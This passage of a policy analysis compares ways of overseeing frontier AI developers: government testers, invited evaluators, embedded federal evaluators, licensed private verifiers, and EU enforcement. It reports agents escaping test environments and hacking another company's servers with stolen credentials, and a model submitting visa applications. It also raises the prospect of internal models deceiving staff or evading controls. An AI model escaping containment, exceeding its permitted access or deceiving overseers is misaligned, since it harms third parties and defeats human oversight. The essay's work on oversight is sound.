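Company reports can also shape which dangers a regulator considers. A state that learns about frontier AI mostly from companies' safety plans will tend to ask about the risks those plans cover, much as California's DMV took its safety case topics from an industry consortium. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would have required the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The department would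 have used notice and comment, so developers could have tried to shape the requirements too.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow." They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

### Government testers

In November 2023, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Staff at both get access to a model, often before its release, and test whether it can help with things like cyberattacks and whether its safeguards hold.

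The British and American institutes both hired from the companies they test. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the American institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Britain pays technical staff an allowance on top of the civil service scale, and in 2025 it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. The American institute began with much less money, up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. A draft bill of June 2026 from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have authorized $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the agency's yearly budget would have been about the cost of training one of the smallest models SB 1047 covered.

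Governments have found it harder to get access to models than to hire staff. Leading developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the British institute access before release. Later that year the British and American institutes both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao 2026) called this a striking turn for an administration that had promised light regulation. A presidential order in June set up reviews that a Roll Call story, carried by ArcaMax, described as voluntary.

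In September 2025 OpenAI reported that testers at CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had good reason to want those flaws found, so its interests matched the government's.

A risk rating is a better test, because a developer might prefer a lower one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models worked without human help and, in every run they completed, broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. An older OpenAI model, which the company had rated one level lower, failed every time. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models.

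The finding is limited because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the institute designed the test itself, with a private security firm, and Britain's cybersecurity agency reviewed it. The test could also have produced the opposite result, as it did for the older model. No American state ever had a comparable independent measurement of a self-driving car.

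The result doesn't show what the institute would do if it disagreed with a developer. OpenAI had already given its models the highest rating, so the institute could agree without embarrassing anyone. Publishing evidence against a low rating would be harder, because no British law requires a developer to give the institute access again. An institute could be captured without anyone asking it for a favor, if its staff worried about losing access or hoped to return to a developer later.

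The institute also has difficulty keeping up with new models. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test network took five months to design, build and secure, and the first models to solve it did so the first time the institute tested them. The two Astra models were released about 11 weeks apart, and the result for the first became public three months after its release.

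A legal right to test models would solve only part of this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore have depended on CAISI's staffing. California's DMV had the same difficulty with applications to test self-driving cars.

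### Evaluators whom a developer invites

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to their models. The developer decides which models METR sees, for how long and under what confidentiality terms. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

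In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. By comparison, the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. But the NTSB can compel a company to hand over records, while METR depends on what the company gives it, as did the law firm that Cruise hired in 2023.

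On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which also gives the researchers' account. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

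Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

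Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements which account is right. A company has good reasons to control what staff tell outsiders, since details of an attack or a security weakness could help criminals. But an invited evaluator learns much of what it knows from employees, whose employer decides afterward whether they said too much. Even if OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more careful with METR. Agreeing in writing before an evaluation starts on what staff may tell the evaluator would reduce this problem.

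The Trump administration now relies on a similar arrangement. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, said the accord raised questions about enforcement. On December 3 the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditors will face the same problem as METR and will also depend on the developers for their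 fees.

### Government evaluators inside the company

In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would put federal evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would answer to the government and would not need a company's invitation. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wanted outsiders to look at companies' work.

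*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other bills before Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
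| Power over release | Commerce secretary can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to meet federal safety standards and evaluators to test them both before internal use and before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues mainly criticized the 18-month delay before most of these measures would start, although the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. At the pace of the two Astra releases, a developer could release about seven more models in that time.

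No state placed an official inside a self-driving car company, so the best evidence about this arrangement comes from other industries. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervisors who worked full time on particular banks. After the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why they had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. Kwak's account of cultural capture predicts this, since an evaluator who spends every day with a company's engineers will probably come to share some of their views. The risk may be greater in AI if the evaluator used to be one of those engineers.

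The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at power plants, but it has limited how long they can stay at one site, traditionally to seven years. Rotating AI evaluators among companies would be easy in one respect, because there are so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs and thought government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry at this scale. Placing 20 evaluators at each lab would take about 100 people. The government would still have to find them, and each would need time to learn a new company's systems after every move.

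The bills are still changing, so researchers can trace influence on them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Its summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Campaign groups had asked Congress for this in a September letter, but no public document shows that the letter caused the change.

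Developers also draft legislation. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim wants strong regulation, and a company that drafts a bill is doing openly what many companies do in meetings. The leak is useful mainly because it will let anyone trace the wording back to Anthropic if Congress later adopts it.

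### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave the examination to private companies. Under the July version, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety plan and precautions were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model. Federal auditors would report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

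Supporters argue that this would bring in people the government could not hire. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for using the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of the industry's specialists while leaving the Commerce Department to set the licensing criteria. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compared the verifiers' work to an independent crash test and stressed that CAISI, not the company, would decide how much risk was acceptable. Supporters also argue that competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests, and that the public would not have to pay for them.

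The main objection is that developers choose their verifiers. A verifier that gives a developer a failing result may lose it as a client, and with about five possible clients, each is about a fifth of the market.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and the researchers had some of the readings checked. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the experimental group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants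 then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most.

There is no measurement of a model's catastrophic risk that an auditor could be caught misreporting, as there is for pollution. Under the July bill, verifiers would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. Suppose three verifiers make honest judgments that vary around the right answer in a bell curve. If the developer can find out which is the most lenient and hires that one, the judgment it gets will on average be too lenient by about 0.85 of a standard deviation, even if nobody is corrupt. With five to choose from, the figure is about 1.16.

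American bank supervision suggests that such differences are large. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule and with the same rating system. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did.

California's DMV dropped its third-party driving test partly because it expected different testers to give inconsistent results. Its 2026 rules let it choose the experts who read a safety case, which keeps developers from shopping for a verifier. Congress could do the same for frontier AI by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all developers. The July bill, as summarized, included neither measure.

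### Models used only inside a company

Two things make all five routes harder for frontier AI than they would have been for self-driving cars.

Self-driving cars are tested on public roads, where outsiders can see what happens. The DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a woman, and a passing driver filmed a Waymo car on the freeway. Nobody outside a developer can see a model that only its staff use. If the model deceives the staff or gets around their controls, there may be no victim to complain and no police report. Outsiders know only about incidents that a company disclosed or that reached someone else's systems, such as Hugging Face's servers. In another incident, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). That incident prompted the federal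 AI task force's first action.

Regulators' access to technical knowledge matters more as companies use AI to build better AI, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that work. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research. A member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases, citing insight into "internal deployments" as a reason to want federal third-party evaluation. The July version of that act covered internal use in its reporting rules and emergency orders.

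The other difference is that few frontier AI experts work outside the developers. PATH had worked on automated vehicles for 27 years when California's DMV hired it. No public institution has worked on frontier AI for that long, and universities can't afford to train models as large as the developers'. The people who set up METR and the government institutes often came from those companies. Some experts changed sides in the self-driving car field too, when Uber hired from Carnegie Mellon, but the university kept testing its own car.

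Knowledge about harm is less scarce than knowledge about models. Security firms know how to defend a network, and the British institute used one to build its test. Biologists can judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work. Police similarly told California what an emergency plan for driverless cars should contain. Such experts also have fewer ties to developers, so a regulator might do well to hire some.

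### Europe's questions about escaped agents

The European Commission has stronger formal powers than any American regulator of frontier AI. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The AI Act also lets the Commission request access to a model's source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

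The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

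The AI Act may not give the Commission access to the information it wants. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company puts it on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes. The exemption makes sense when experiments stay inside the laboratory, but it fits badly when one breaks into another company's servers. If the lawyers are right, EU regulators can examine a released model in detail but have to rely on the developer's own account of an unreleased one.

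The inquiry also began with information the companies had volunteered. A heavy penalty might discourage the next company from disclosing an escape, unless it expects a heavier penalty for hiding one. Cruise lost its permits for the information it left out as well as for the crash.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The ordinary American federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year, and senior researchers at developers can earn several times that. Exempting technical staff from the scale would give regulators more recruits to choose from. The best evidence for higher pay comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays an allowance and has staff who can test a developer's rating. However, its public mission and early access to models may attract people as much as the money does.

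Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they can join a company they regulated. Research on how future jobs affect officials' decisions is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show their skill.

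Barring evaluators from working for a developer for two years after they leave government would make hiring unusually hard in AI, because many of the people best able to do the job would probably refuse it. A narrower rule could keep officials off cases that involve a former employer or a company they are negotiating with, but with only five companies, even that would often leave few people available.

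Agencies could help outsiders trace industry influence by publishing a list of their meetings with companies and the documents they receive. The public learned of Uber's emails with the Arizona governor's staff only because reporters requested them, and nobody outside the negotiations can say who got the audits removed from SB 53. There is little evidence that disclosure alone changes what regulators decide, and companies could have trade associations or consultants handle sensitive conversations unless the disclosure rule covered them too.

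The public-interest groups Wagner describes drop out because taking part costs too much. California's utility regulator addresses this by ordering utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. A similar fund for AI could pay university researchers or civil society groups to examine a developer's claims. The fund would need to give them access as well as money, since an expert who sees only a redacted safety plan can't say much about what the company left out. PATH's work for California is the closest precedent in self-driving cars.
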